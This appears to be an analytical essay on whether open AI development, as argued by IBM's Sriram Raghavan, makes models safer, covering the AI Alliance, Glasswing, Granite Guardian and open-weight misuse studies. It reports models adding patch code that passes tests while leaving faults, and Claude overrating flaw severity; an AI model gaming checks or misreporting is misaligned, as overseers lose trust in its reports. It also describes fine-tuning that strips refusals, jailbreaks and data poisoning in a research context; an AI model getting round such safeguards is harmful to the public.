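# Sriram Raghavan's argument that open innovation makes AI safer and more trustworthy

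## Raghavan, IBM and the dispute over open models

Sriram Raghavan is a computer scientist and IBM executive. He was running the company's AI research in December 2023, when IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. Raghavan argues that AI becomes safer and easier to trust when many institutions work in public on the models, the data, the tests and even the definition of safety. He calls this open innovation. Companies such as OpenAI and Google, which like the open camp have a large financial stake in the dispute, keep their strongest models in-house and sell access to them, partly for safety, they say.

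### Raghavan's career

Raghavan has spent more than two decades at IBM. He studied at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras and at Stanford, then started at IBM's Almaden Research Center in California, where he worked on natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), data management and distributed systems. According to IBM's official biography, *Sriram Raghavan*, he later directed IBM's research lab in India and was chief technology officer for India and South Asia. Around 2019 he became vice president of IBM Research AI, a promotion Mohapatra reported in *This techie holds the key to IBM's huge bet*, an article for an Indian business newspaper.

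That job was partly scientific and partly commercial. He led more than 750 researchers and engineers and was responsible for moving their work into IBM's software business, according to *Sriram Raghavan*, a profile from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, where he held the IBM chair. So when he spoke in favor of open AI in 2023, his duties as a research head already included supplying IBM with products to sell.

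He has since moved fully to the product side, as general manager of IBM Software in India and of the company's Software Innovation Lab, a global group that turns research into products. IBM's biography doesn't date the move. IBM (2025) still called him vice president for AI research in a press release of 26 February 2025 for a new version of Granite, its family of mostly small language models. The earliest dated use of his new title seems to be in Business Standard's *AI will create more software, transform developers' roles* (2026), from 2 November 2026, so the move must have happened in the roughly twenty months between.

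### What an outsider can do with a model

A language model computes its replies using weights, numbers (often many billions of them) that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model predicts text well. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. Most of the dispute over openness is about who gets the weights, but not all of it, as Meta's Llama models illustrate.

If Meta had kept Llama's weights to itself, Llama would be a closed model, like the ones behind ChatGPT. A hospital that wanted it to summarise patients' notes would have to send each note to a service Meta controlled. Hospital staff could test the model on difficult notes and make whatever adjustments Meta allowed, but they could not look inside it, and Meta could change or withdraw it at any time. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, described OpenAI's arrangement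 similarly, saying that developers need permission to use its models and cannot download them. Companies that kept their models closed cited both competition and safety as reasons.

In reality Meta gives Llama's weights away, which makes it an open-weight model. The hospital can download it and run it on its own machines, so the notes never leave the building, and can keep the same version for years. Its engineers can study the model's internal activity and fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. People with worse intentions can fine-tune it too. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that President Biden's executive order on AI, from the autumn of 2023, cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" from publishing weights and risks such as the removal of safeguards.

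The hospital still cannot find out what Llama learned from, because Meta does not disclose the training data, Fortune (2024) reported. Meta also restricts what people may do with the model, and at the time its licence ruled out military uses. Llama therefore does not meet the definition of open-source AI set by the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that looks after the term. Under that definition, a model must come with its weights, a free licence, and enough code and information about its data for others to try to build a comparable model from scratch. If Llama met the definition, the hospital could try this itself. It could also look into whether an odd pattern in the summaries came from the training data, and pass its own version of the model on to anybody for any purpose.

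Meta has called Llama open source all the same. Researchers who examined the claim for Llama 2 in 2023 found it "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", a verdict that Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*, set beside Meta's leading role in the new group. The complaint bears on Raghavan's argument too, since a benefit that depends on seeing the data does not follow from a release of weights alone. (He told Lazzaro that openness comes in degrees and that the Alliance had yet to settle on a definition.)

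IBM's licence terms are looser than Meta's. The company released Granite 3.0 under Apache 2, a standard free licence that lets businesses modify the models, according to Fierce Network. A free licence sets out what people may do with a model, but they may still not know what data it was trained on.

### The founding of the AI Alliance

IBM and Meta announced the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with "over 50" founding members and collaborators. The launch statement lists 57 names, including the two founders and Red Hat, a software company that IBM owns. The chip makers AMD, Intel and Cerebras joined, as did Dell, Oracle and Sony. Hugging Face, whose website many developers use to share models, and Stability AI, which makes image generators, also joined. The list also includes eighteen universities and a few names that one might not expect in an industry coalition: CERN, NASA, the US National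 Science Foundation and the Cleveland Clinic.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were missing. They had already formed their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Darío Gil, who headed IBM Research, complained to Weiss that a year of conversation about AI had revolved around "a very small number of institutions". Gil answered "You know who" when Weiss asked which ones he meant.

The founders set out six areas of work. The first covers benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted tools for safety, security and trust, and is the closest to Raghavan's argument. The second is open foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build), including multilingual and scientific ones. The third is software that makes it easier to run AI on a wider range of chips, which probably suits the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Cerebras. The other three are skills and academic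 research, educational material for the public and policymakers, and events and initiatives to encourage open development. The founders mention safety in several of these areas, but only the first is mainly about it. The other five would also make sense for a group that only wanted open AI to grow.

A long membership list is also weaker evidence of agreement than it might seem. Members could choose which projects to start or join, and Gil told Weiss that the founders were still working out how to govern the group. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, endorsed the AI Alliance and said that AI is better when people develop it openly, but he added that the group could help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not".

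The announcement came at a good moment for its sponsors. OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November, and he had only just returned. Businesses that relied on OpenAI's closed models had spent some days wondering who would run the company. Negotiators in Brussels were about to hold what they hoped would be the last talks on the EU AI Act. Lazzaro, citing Reuters, reported that rules for foundation models had become the main obstacle. According to O'Brien, negotiators were still arguing over a provision that could exempt some "free and open-source AI components" from rules for commercial models. In Washington, Biden's order had given the commerce secretary until the following July to recommend what to do about models with public weights. The definition of "open" was about to have legal consequences, and companies whose models counted as open stood to gain from a broad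 one.

By the end of its first year, the AI Alliance had grown to more than 140 member organisations in 23 countries, with 93 projects and over 1,200 people in its working groups. Its safety and trust group had compiled a guide to evaluation tools, including Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, which are guardrail models that check another model's inputs or outputs for harmful or false content. The group had also begun assembling training data with clear licences and a traceable origin. This record consists mostly of counts of people and projects, which don't show whether any AI system became safer. The Alliance also lobbied, giving the US Department of Commerce its views on open weights and opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models.

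The AI Alliance now consists of two non-profit organisations. The AI Alliance Community, which has the American tax status of a charity, works on open data, evaluation, safety research and education. The AI Alliance Association, which has the status of a trade association, builds open-source agents, models and applications, and handles advocacy with industry and government. The division is sensible, and it makes the Alliance easier to judge because separate organisations handle safety research and the promotion of members' business.

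### What IBM stands to gain

IBM gives away its Granite models and makes money by selling watsonx, a platform on which companies build and run AI, along with Red Hat's software and the services to make it all work. The models are small by design. Tech Brew's *Why IBM is focused on small language models* (2025) described IBM as trying to build "a niche in open-source efficiency", and Kate Soule, who manages the Granite line, explained the same strategy in an interview with RedMonk that IBM sponsored. Millward (2026), in *IBM CEO Krishna*, reported that IBM's AI revenue was running at more than $4 billion a year in early 2026, although that figure covers all of IBM's AI business and not just the part that depends on open models.

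IBM can sell more easily to customers who use open-weight models than to those who use closed ones. Customers who use a closed model pay its developer and often run it on the developer's platform. Customers who download an open-weight model pay nothing for it, but they need machines to run it on, software to manage it and perhaps technical support. IBM was in a similar position in the 1990s, when it backed the open-source operating system Linux while Microsoft was selling Windows.

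IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, makes a commercial case for open models in *IBM CEO* (2026), based on cost and control. The article discloses which of the products it mentions are sold by IBM. Krishna told business leaders that they keep any savings on their own infrastructure, whereas another company can change the discount it offers on its platform. He described a task in which AI agents designed hardware for quantum error correction. An open-weight model produced a design with a 52-fold speedup for $26. A leading proprietary model reached a 204-fold speedup for $299, about four times the speedup at over eleven times the cost. Krishna advised using the cheaper model to explore hundreds of early candidates and paying for the expensive one when finalising the chip.

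Two weeks later, in an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Krishna said that four out of every five tokens might run through open-weight models in three to five years' time, and he seemed to lean towards three. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that models read and write.) IBM would benefit if customers believed this forecast. EconoTimes, which reported the interview, pointed out that the forecast is about tokens, not users or revenue. By Krishna's own figure, AI agents read roughly 600 words for every word they write, so a company could give the bulk reading to a cheap open-weight model and still spend most of its budget on a closed one.

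IBM's commercial interest in open models is a reason to check Raghavan's claims. People with something to sell can mislead without lying, by choosing their examples. One would expect a company in IBM's position to talk about the flaws that outsiders find in open systems, say less about the safeguards that outsiders remove from them, and accept a loose standard for how much a developer must publish before its model counts as open. On those points, Raghavan's argument needs support from people who gain nothing by it. For the same reason, remarks that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight, such as Krishna's admission that the closed model made the better chip design.

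But IBM's financial interest in open models does not make Raghavan's argument false. Whether public testing catches more faults than private testing does not depend on what IBM sells. Opponents of open models have commercial interests too. Chris Padilla, who leads IBM's government affairs team, accused them of "regulatory capture", meaning that they wanted to bend the rules to their own advantage. Padilla had an obvious motive for saying so, but Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had granted part of the point that April. In remarks that O'Brien quoted, Sutskever said that there are "near-term and commercial incentives against open source". If a financial stake disqualified people from the debate, hardly anyone who builds these systems could take part.

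Sutskever also worried about future systems so capable that nobody should publish them, such as an AI that had learned to start its own biological laboratory. IBM makes small models for business, so it can do very well from openness without having to decide whether to release such a system. A good safety record for its Granite models would therefore be weak evidence about what happens when someone releases one.

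## Whether outside scrutiny makes models safer and more trustworthy

Raghavan's argument depends on outsiders finding faults that a model's developer has missed, and on someone then fixing them. IBM's policy statement *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) says that open models make people more likely to find and patch vulnerabilities. His colleagues usually support this claim with the history of open-source software.

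### The comparison with open-source software

Darío Gil called the idea that closed AI is safer "patently false" in an interview at the South by Southwest festival for The Six Five's *Why the Future of AI Should be Open* (2024). He said that people had once made the same accusation against Linux. Gil argued that many more talented people look at a complex system if it is open, and that someone who spots a problem can also fix it. With a closed system, he said, users have to trust that people behind the scenes are taking care of it.

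Rob Thomas, who runs IBM's software business, extended this argument in *Open Source, After Mythos* (2026). He accepted that a company can do well by keeping tight control of a new product, but argued that once other institutions rely on a technology, no single company can anticipate every way it might fail or people might abuse it. At that scale, he wrote, security improves "more often through scrutiny than through concealment", though he did not claim that open source removes risk. To make software secure, he recommended combining open code with "serious governance, active maintenance, and broad scrutiny", and he thought this increasingly applied to AI models too.

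Linux is a good example for supporters of open innovation. Its source code has been public since the 1990s, so attackers can read it as easily as defenders can, yet banks and governments still run it.

But a model's weights are not much like source code. Software engineers can usually point to the line that causes a fault. For example, Anthropic's AI found a flaw in NSS, a security library that Firefox uses, that came from a limit of 22 on a list that could have 23 items. An engineer can see that mistake in the code, correct it and send the correction to everybody.

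A language model has no such line. If it gives dangerous advice about medicines, the cause lies somewhere among billions of numbers, hardly any of which mean anything on their own. People mostly find the fault by asking the model questions. Fixing it is also less precise, because engineers have to train the model further on better examples and then check that they haven't made something else worse.

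Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who appeared alongside Gil, is a committed supporter of open source, but he warned that analogies can be dangerous. His group developed Spark, a popular system for processing large amounts of data, with a university's resources. Universities don't have the data and computing power to train a large new model, so an academic who finds a deep fault in one may be unable to build a better version. Stoica also argued that outsiders need the training data and methods as well as the weights, so that they know what went into a model before they rely on it.

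### What outsiders can do with weights

Researchers can learn about a model from its weights even though they can't read them the way they would read a program. A researcher who has downloaded a model can ask it 100,000 questions without anyone's permission and publish results that the developer dislikes. She can also switch off parts of the model to see how its answers change. This is slow, but it can reveal things that questions alone would miss.

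The company behind a closed model may allow some outside scrutiny. It can give researchers free use of the model, arrange deeper access for a few of them and promise not to sue people who test it in good faith. But the company decides who gets access, and it can replace the model halfway through a study. Open weights therefore have a real advantage in giving outsiders more freedom to examine a model, though outsiders might not use it.

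IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, from 2025, mentions nearly 36,000 downloads of the company's three best guardrail models. Some of the people who downloaded the models may have examined them closely, but others probably just wanted a working filter, so the count doesn't show how much scrutiny the models received. Open-source software has had the same problem for decades, and Anthropic inadvertently measured it in 2026.

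### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than all but a few human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not publish the weights or sell general access. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected defenders access to the model, so they could search their own software before attackers had a similar tool. The program had about 50 partners at first (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*), including Microsoft and Cisco. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects.

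This is a rival to Raghavan's method, since the developer picks who does the scrutinising. The scrutiny also concerns flaws in ordinary programs such as LibreOffice and the FreeBSD operating system, not in AI models. A closed model inspected this software, which was open to everyone.

The results are awkward for Gil all the same. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software as of 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anyone could have read this code, and thousands of flaws were still in it. (Closed code may be no better. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software. Neither total comes with a figure for how much code the model searched, so they can't settle which kind of software is safer.)

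Then somebody has to do the repairs. For VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity went through the ledger in which Anthropic tracks 7,349 of the findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave the breakdown:

| Status in Anthropic's ledger, 2 November 2026 | Findings |
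|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Only about 4% of the flaws reported to maintainers were marked as fixed. In the eight weeks before the count, Anthropic's total grew by nearly 12,000 findings, while the number of fixes grew by 15.

That is probably too harsh on Glasswing. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard. The dashboard lists 629 flaws as patched because it includes every fix that maintainers released after a report, whether or not they replied to it. Neither figure includes the partners' repairs to their own products. Many of the reports were also recent, and patches take time. As Cornelißen pointed out, VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has an interest of its own. But even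 by Anthropic's count, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch.

Too few people are available to check the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Anthropic responded with a scanner that lets projects request the findings and sort through them themselves, which shifts the work to maintainers, many of them volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck tallied, he had rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess. Claude also seems to overstate how serious flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude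 and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

AI might eventually do the repairs as well, but in mid-2026 it could not do them reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws under varying conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Sometimes they added code that passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place.

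In Gil's account, the person who spots a problem can also fix it. Judging by Glasswing, these are separate jobs, and finding problems can become very easy while fixing them stays hard. Thomas's version of the argument is stronger because he made active maintenance a condition. An open-weight model needs maintenance too. If a university finds that a model gives bad medical advice, it can publish the finding and perhaps retrain its own copy, but most users won't benefit until the developer releases a better version and they switch to it.

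VulnCheck's count is much weaker evidence about whether companies should publish weights. None of the flaws were in a model. Anthropic also didn't release Mythos's weights, so there is no open release to compare with the restricted one. If it had released them, more people could have helped check the findings and fix the flaws. But maintainers could also have received even more bad reports, and attackers would have had the same tool as defenders. We can't tell from the count which effect would have been larger.

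Restricted access makes a developer's claims harder to check. The security expert Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also found something "fishy" in the figures and objected that Anthropic expected outsiders to trust it without seeing the details.

Anthropic's ledger partly answers that objection. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full report. It releases the report once maintainers have had time to make a repair. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that anyone can then recalculate the hash to see whether the company has altered the report in the meantime. A closed developer can therefore make some of its claims checkable, but outsiders still cannot examine Mythos itself. Access has widened since the spring, and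 in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another program into three tiers, though it still decides who belongs in each.

### Granite Guardian

IBM's guardrail model, Granite Guardian, is a better test of what openness adds because it is itself an open AI model. IBM fine-tuned it from its Granite language models, and it can work alongside any other language model, open or closed.

Suppose a bank uses Granite Guardian with a chatbot. The bank's software first sends each customer's message to Granite Guardian, along with the name of a risk, such as violence. Granite Guardian answers yes if it detects the risk and no if it doesn't, with a confidence score. The bank decides what score is high enough to block the message. If the message passes, the chatbot writes a reply, and the software can send the reply to Granite Guardian before the customer sees it. The risks include social bias, profanity,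 sexual content and unethical behavior. Granite Guardian can also check customers' messages for jailbreaking, which means trying to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules.

The model can also check whether a reply agrees with the documents the chatbot looked up. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) give an example about an Andy Warhol film. The source text gives both the date Jonas Mekas first showed the film, July 16, 1964, and Mekas's date of birth. If a reply gives his date of birth as the screening date, the source doesn't support it, and Granite Guardian should flag it.

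Outsiders can download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence and test the model on their own material. They can also read how IBM made it. Padhi and colleagues published their instructions to the people who labelled the training examples as safe or unsafe, and how often these people agreed. Three people labelled each example independently. The labellers agreed least about jailbreaking, so the training labels are presumably least reliable there.

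IBM described the labellers as diverse, and the paper lists 18 with a fair mix of ages, ethnic backgrounds and levels of education. But all 18 lived in the United States, eight in Florida. Because IBM published the list, a hospital in Jakarta has grounds to ask whether these labellers would recognise an Indonesian insult.

The main independent test is *GuardBench*, built by Bassani and Sanchez (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A guardrail model has to label each text in the test as safe or unsafe. Bassani and Sanchez chose 35 datasets from more than 100 and added five of their own. Four of the new datasets are translations of about 31,000 English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish, and the fifth contains safe and unsafe answers to dangerous questions. The researchers also released the software that runs the test, so any laboratory with a model's weights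 can repeat it.

The leaderboard uses a measure called F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe texts that a model catches) with precision (the share of its warnings that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The larger version of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 came first on the GuardBench leaderboard in 2025, with an average score of 86.4 out of 100. A model that catches 90% of unsafe texts, and is right in 80% of its warnings, scores about 85. The best model from any other developer was Nvidia's adaptation of Meta's Llama Guard, with 82.2. IBM models took six of the top ten places.

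Most of that lead comes from prompts. The average combines six scores: one for English prompts, four for the translations, and one for answers written by AI. IBM trained Granite Guardian only on English, so its 85 to 86 in the other languages is impressive. On the AI answers, Granite Guardian got 86.2 and OpenSafetyLab's MD-Judge got 85.9. A company that mostly wants to check its chatbot's answers would have little reason to prefer one over the other on this evidence.

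The average also doesn't show whether a filter blocks too much or too little. A clinic may prefer the first error, and a site for novelists the second. For this reason, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a later comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with Nvidia, separates the two errors. It includes the newer Granite Guardian 4.1.

IBM Research overstated the GuardBench result by presenting the benchmark as a measure of how well models detect harmful content, invented facts and jailbreaks. Bassani and Sanchez had deliberately left out datasets designed to test jailbreaking, and their labels are about harm, not factual accuracy. Readers can catch the error because the two researchers published their rules for choosing datasets.

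One weakness of public tests is that developers can end up training their models on the test questions. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guardrail models and found that all did worse on newly written prompts. A Granite Guardian model's performance dropped the least, but the model sometimes produced harmful text instead of blocking it.

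People outside IBM tested its models, as Raghavan's argument requires, and they confirmed some strengths and found a serious fault. But a good guardrail model is only one part of a safe system, and the GuardBench leaderboard can't show that open guardrail models are better than closed ones because every model on it has public weights.

### Openness and transparency

Much of the information that makes Granite Guardian easy to examine is in the paper rather than the weights. Raghavan's idea of openness includes both, but companies often provide one without the other. Meta published Llama's weights without its training data, and a company could also keep its weights private but explain a great deal about its model.

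The best evidence on this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment of how much AI companies disclose about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover how the company made the model, including its data, workers and energy use. Another 30 cover the model itself, such as its abilities, risks and release terms, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and whether the company reports misuse. Only one of the 100 indicators is about whether the company publishes the model's weights.

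IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three years, and disclosed six things that no other company did. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also changed many of the indicators. Scores varied widely among developers of open models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which are far more influential in open AI, averaged 30, below the overall average that includes companies with closed models. Writer, which Wan and colleagues do not count among the open developers, came second overall.

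Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score better, which explains some of the difference. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit reports, so the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Meta did submit one, but its score still fell by half from the year before.

The type of customer also seems to matter. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which probably want to know about a model's data before they build products on it. That demand may explain IBM's score of 95 as much as its belief in openness does.

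David Cox, who is in charge of AI models at IBM Research, treats disclosure as part of being open. In *Open Source Wins*, he complained about "so-called open models" whose developers revealed nothing about their training data, and cited IBM's score of 95 as proof that it behaves differently. He also argued that disclosure protects against poisoning, in which somebody plants bad data so that a model learns to misbehave. Cox wrote that the problem is solved if everyone knows what the training data was and where it came from. That goes too far, because people with a list of sources know where to look for poisoned data, but they still have to find it and trust that the list is complete.

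A high score gives people better reasons to trust a company. A hospital can learn where the data came from, what risks the developer tested for and whether anyone outside the company took part. It can compare these answers with its own needs and later hold the developer to what it published. Publishing details also makes lying riskier for the company, because a former employee or a rival may notice.

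But the index measures disclosure, not how models behave. Wan and colleagues give a developer credit for testing its model for risks and publishing the results at release, even if the results are bad. In principle, a developer could score 100 by fully describing a dangerous model, or close to zero by keeping quiet about a very safe one. IBM's 95 is good evidence that the company is candid about Granite, but somebody has to test Granite to find out whether it behaves well.

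Even then, the hospital would have trouble interpreting the results. Wan and colleagues found that no company, including IBM, adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so a high score could mean either that a model recognises danger or that it was trained on the test questions.

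## Whether openness answers misuse and proliferation

Outside scrutiny helps users such as hospitals, which want faults in their language models fixed, as the developers do. But companies that keep their weights private say they worry about criminals, who would rather leave the faults unfixed. They also worry about proliferation, the spread of dangerous abilities to anybody who wants them.

### The case for keeping weights private

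In 2023, the year IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accepted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that open source had done more good than harm for most software, and for most AI up to then. But they expected some highly capable models of the near future to be too risky to publish, at least at first, because criminals might use them to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure.

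The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, strengthen a safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers. People can then fine-tune the model on their own machines until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't see what they ask it. Seger and colleagues wrote that there is "no 'undo' function" if serious harm follows. The developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal has good reason to keep the old one.

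By 2025 the leading laboratories were warning that the danger was close. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects some of their warnings. Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it switched on stricter protections. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. These companies sell the models they warn about, and a warning also advertises a model's capabilities. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no model to sell, and its researchers wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, control access to it or withdraw it.

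Closed weights also carry risk, because someone could steal them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025, but AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. A thief would also lack a developer's legal and commercial reasons to behave well.

### Raghavan's reply

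VentureBeat interviewed Raghavan about misuse when the AI Alliance launched. In the article, which survives as AIPressRoom's *IBM, Meta launch AI Alliance with over 50 tech members*, he said the conversation had to be about more than "just which models are risky and what bad people will do with that". He said the Alliance was "not minimizing in any way" the risks of giving everyone indiscriminate access to models, but he rejected leaving AI to a "proprietary, small group of institutions" and then over-regulating it. He wanted open innovation instead, with shared benchmarks for safe behaviour.

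Raghavan therefore accepts that the risk is real but disagrees with the proposed remedy. He describes that remedy as leaving everything to a few companies, which is a little unfair to Seger and colleagues. They proposed releasing models in stages, giving researchers and auditors special access, and putting some decisions under democratic oversight.

Raghavan did not tell VentureBeat what a developer should do about a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. The Alliance's launch statement comes closest to an answer. According to Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (2023), the founders said collaboration would help people identify specific risks and reduce them before a product goes out. That is sensible, since a release that can't be taken back should be tested first. But most benchmarks test a model as its developer made it, so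 they don't measure what a criminal could do with an altered version.

On the day of the launch, IBM's policy team offered a legal answer in *Why We Must Protect an Open Innovation Ecosystem for AI*, by Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab. Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* quotes his two recommendations. The first is "precision regulation", under which governments regulate what people do with AI, whether the model is open or closed, and do not require a licence to build it. New argued that a licensing system would limit competition and could make AI less safe. The second is for governments to support openly developed standards and prioritise open access to safety research.

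The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* gives a good example of why uses matter. Summarising a restaurant menu and summarising a patient's symptoms are the same technical task, but the second can hurt someone. A hospital knows which one it is doing and a regulator can inspect the hospital, but nobody can inspect an anonymous person who runs a model at home to plan a crime. That crime is already illegal, so precision regulation adds little. The only company that could have prevented the misuse is the one that published the weights.

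### Marginal risk

Publishing a model's weights can do harm only to the extent that people couldn't have done the same harm without them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this extra harm marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They included academics and people from Meta and Hugging Face, both members of the AI Alliance.

To estimate how much harm open models add, an analyst first names a threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources. She works out how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences work. Then she looks for evidence that open models add to the harm and asks how easily people could defend against the added harm. Finally, she states her assumptions and uncertainties.

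Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into small companies' networks. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Tools available to the criminals | Successful break-ins, modest new model | Successful break-ins, very capable new model |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tools only | 20 | 20 |
| Existing tools and a closed model | 23 | 40 |
| Existing tools and an open-weight model | 25 | 200 |

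Publishing the modest model's weights adds five break-ins compared with existing tools, and only two compared with selling access to it. If companies used the model to repair their own networks, the total might fall below 20. Publishing the very capable model adds 180 break-ins compared with existing tools. It adds 160 compared with keeping the model closed, because the developer's monitoring would prevent many break-ins. But if somebody else has already published an equally capable model, the starting point is already 200 break-ins, and a second release adds almost nothing.

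This last feature is also a weakness. Ten releases that each add five break-ins would raise the total from 20 to 70, even though each looked harmless by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can add up. Kapoor and colleagues also said their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits and any risks nobody has thought of.

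Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out parts of the analysis. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, where attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could tailor open image models to a particular victim and run them on a phone, and several incidents had already occurred.

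In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Researchers ran this experiment, so it is evidence of the model's ability but not of actual harm. Still, an assessment that assumed attackers gain little from open models would need redoing.

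Defenders get the same models as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

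### Testing the altered model

OpenAI tried to measure the worst case in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests, and it soon refused almost none of them while keeping its general abilities. Then they trained it to be as good as possible at biology and cybersecurity.

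They compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The extra cybersecurity training hardly helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

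OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights after its safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that even the altered model did not reach the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss.

Raghavan's case needs tests like this one, which account for the irreversibility of open release by assuming that safeguards will fail. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the rival open models didn't receive the same malicious training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. On the other hand, the training dataset was small, and most of the biology tests used harmless questions as proxies for dangerous ones. Wallace and colleagues called their results noisy and warned developers to consider absolute risk as well as risk relative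 to existing models, because a series of small increases could reach a dangerous level.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to build a model that would be less useful to an attacker. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Before training some of them, they removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

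The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks but had learned little of the dangerous material. They also resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack combining a search tool with further training.

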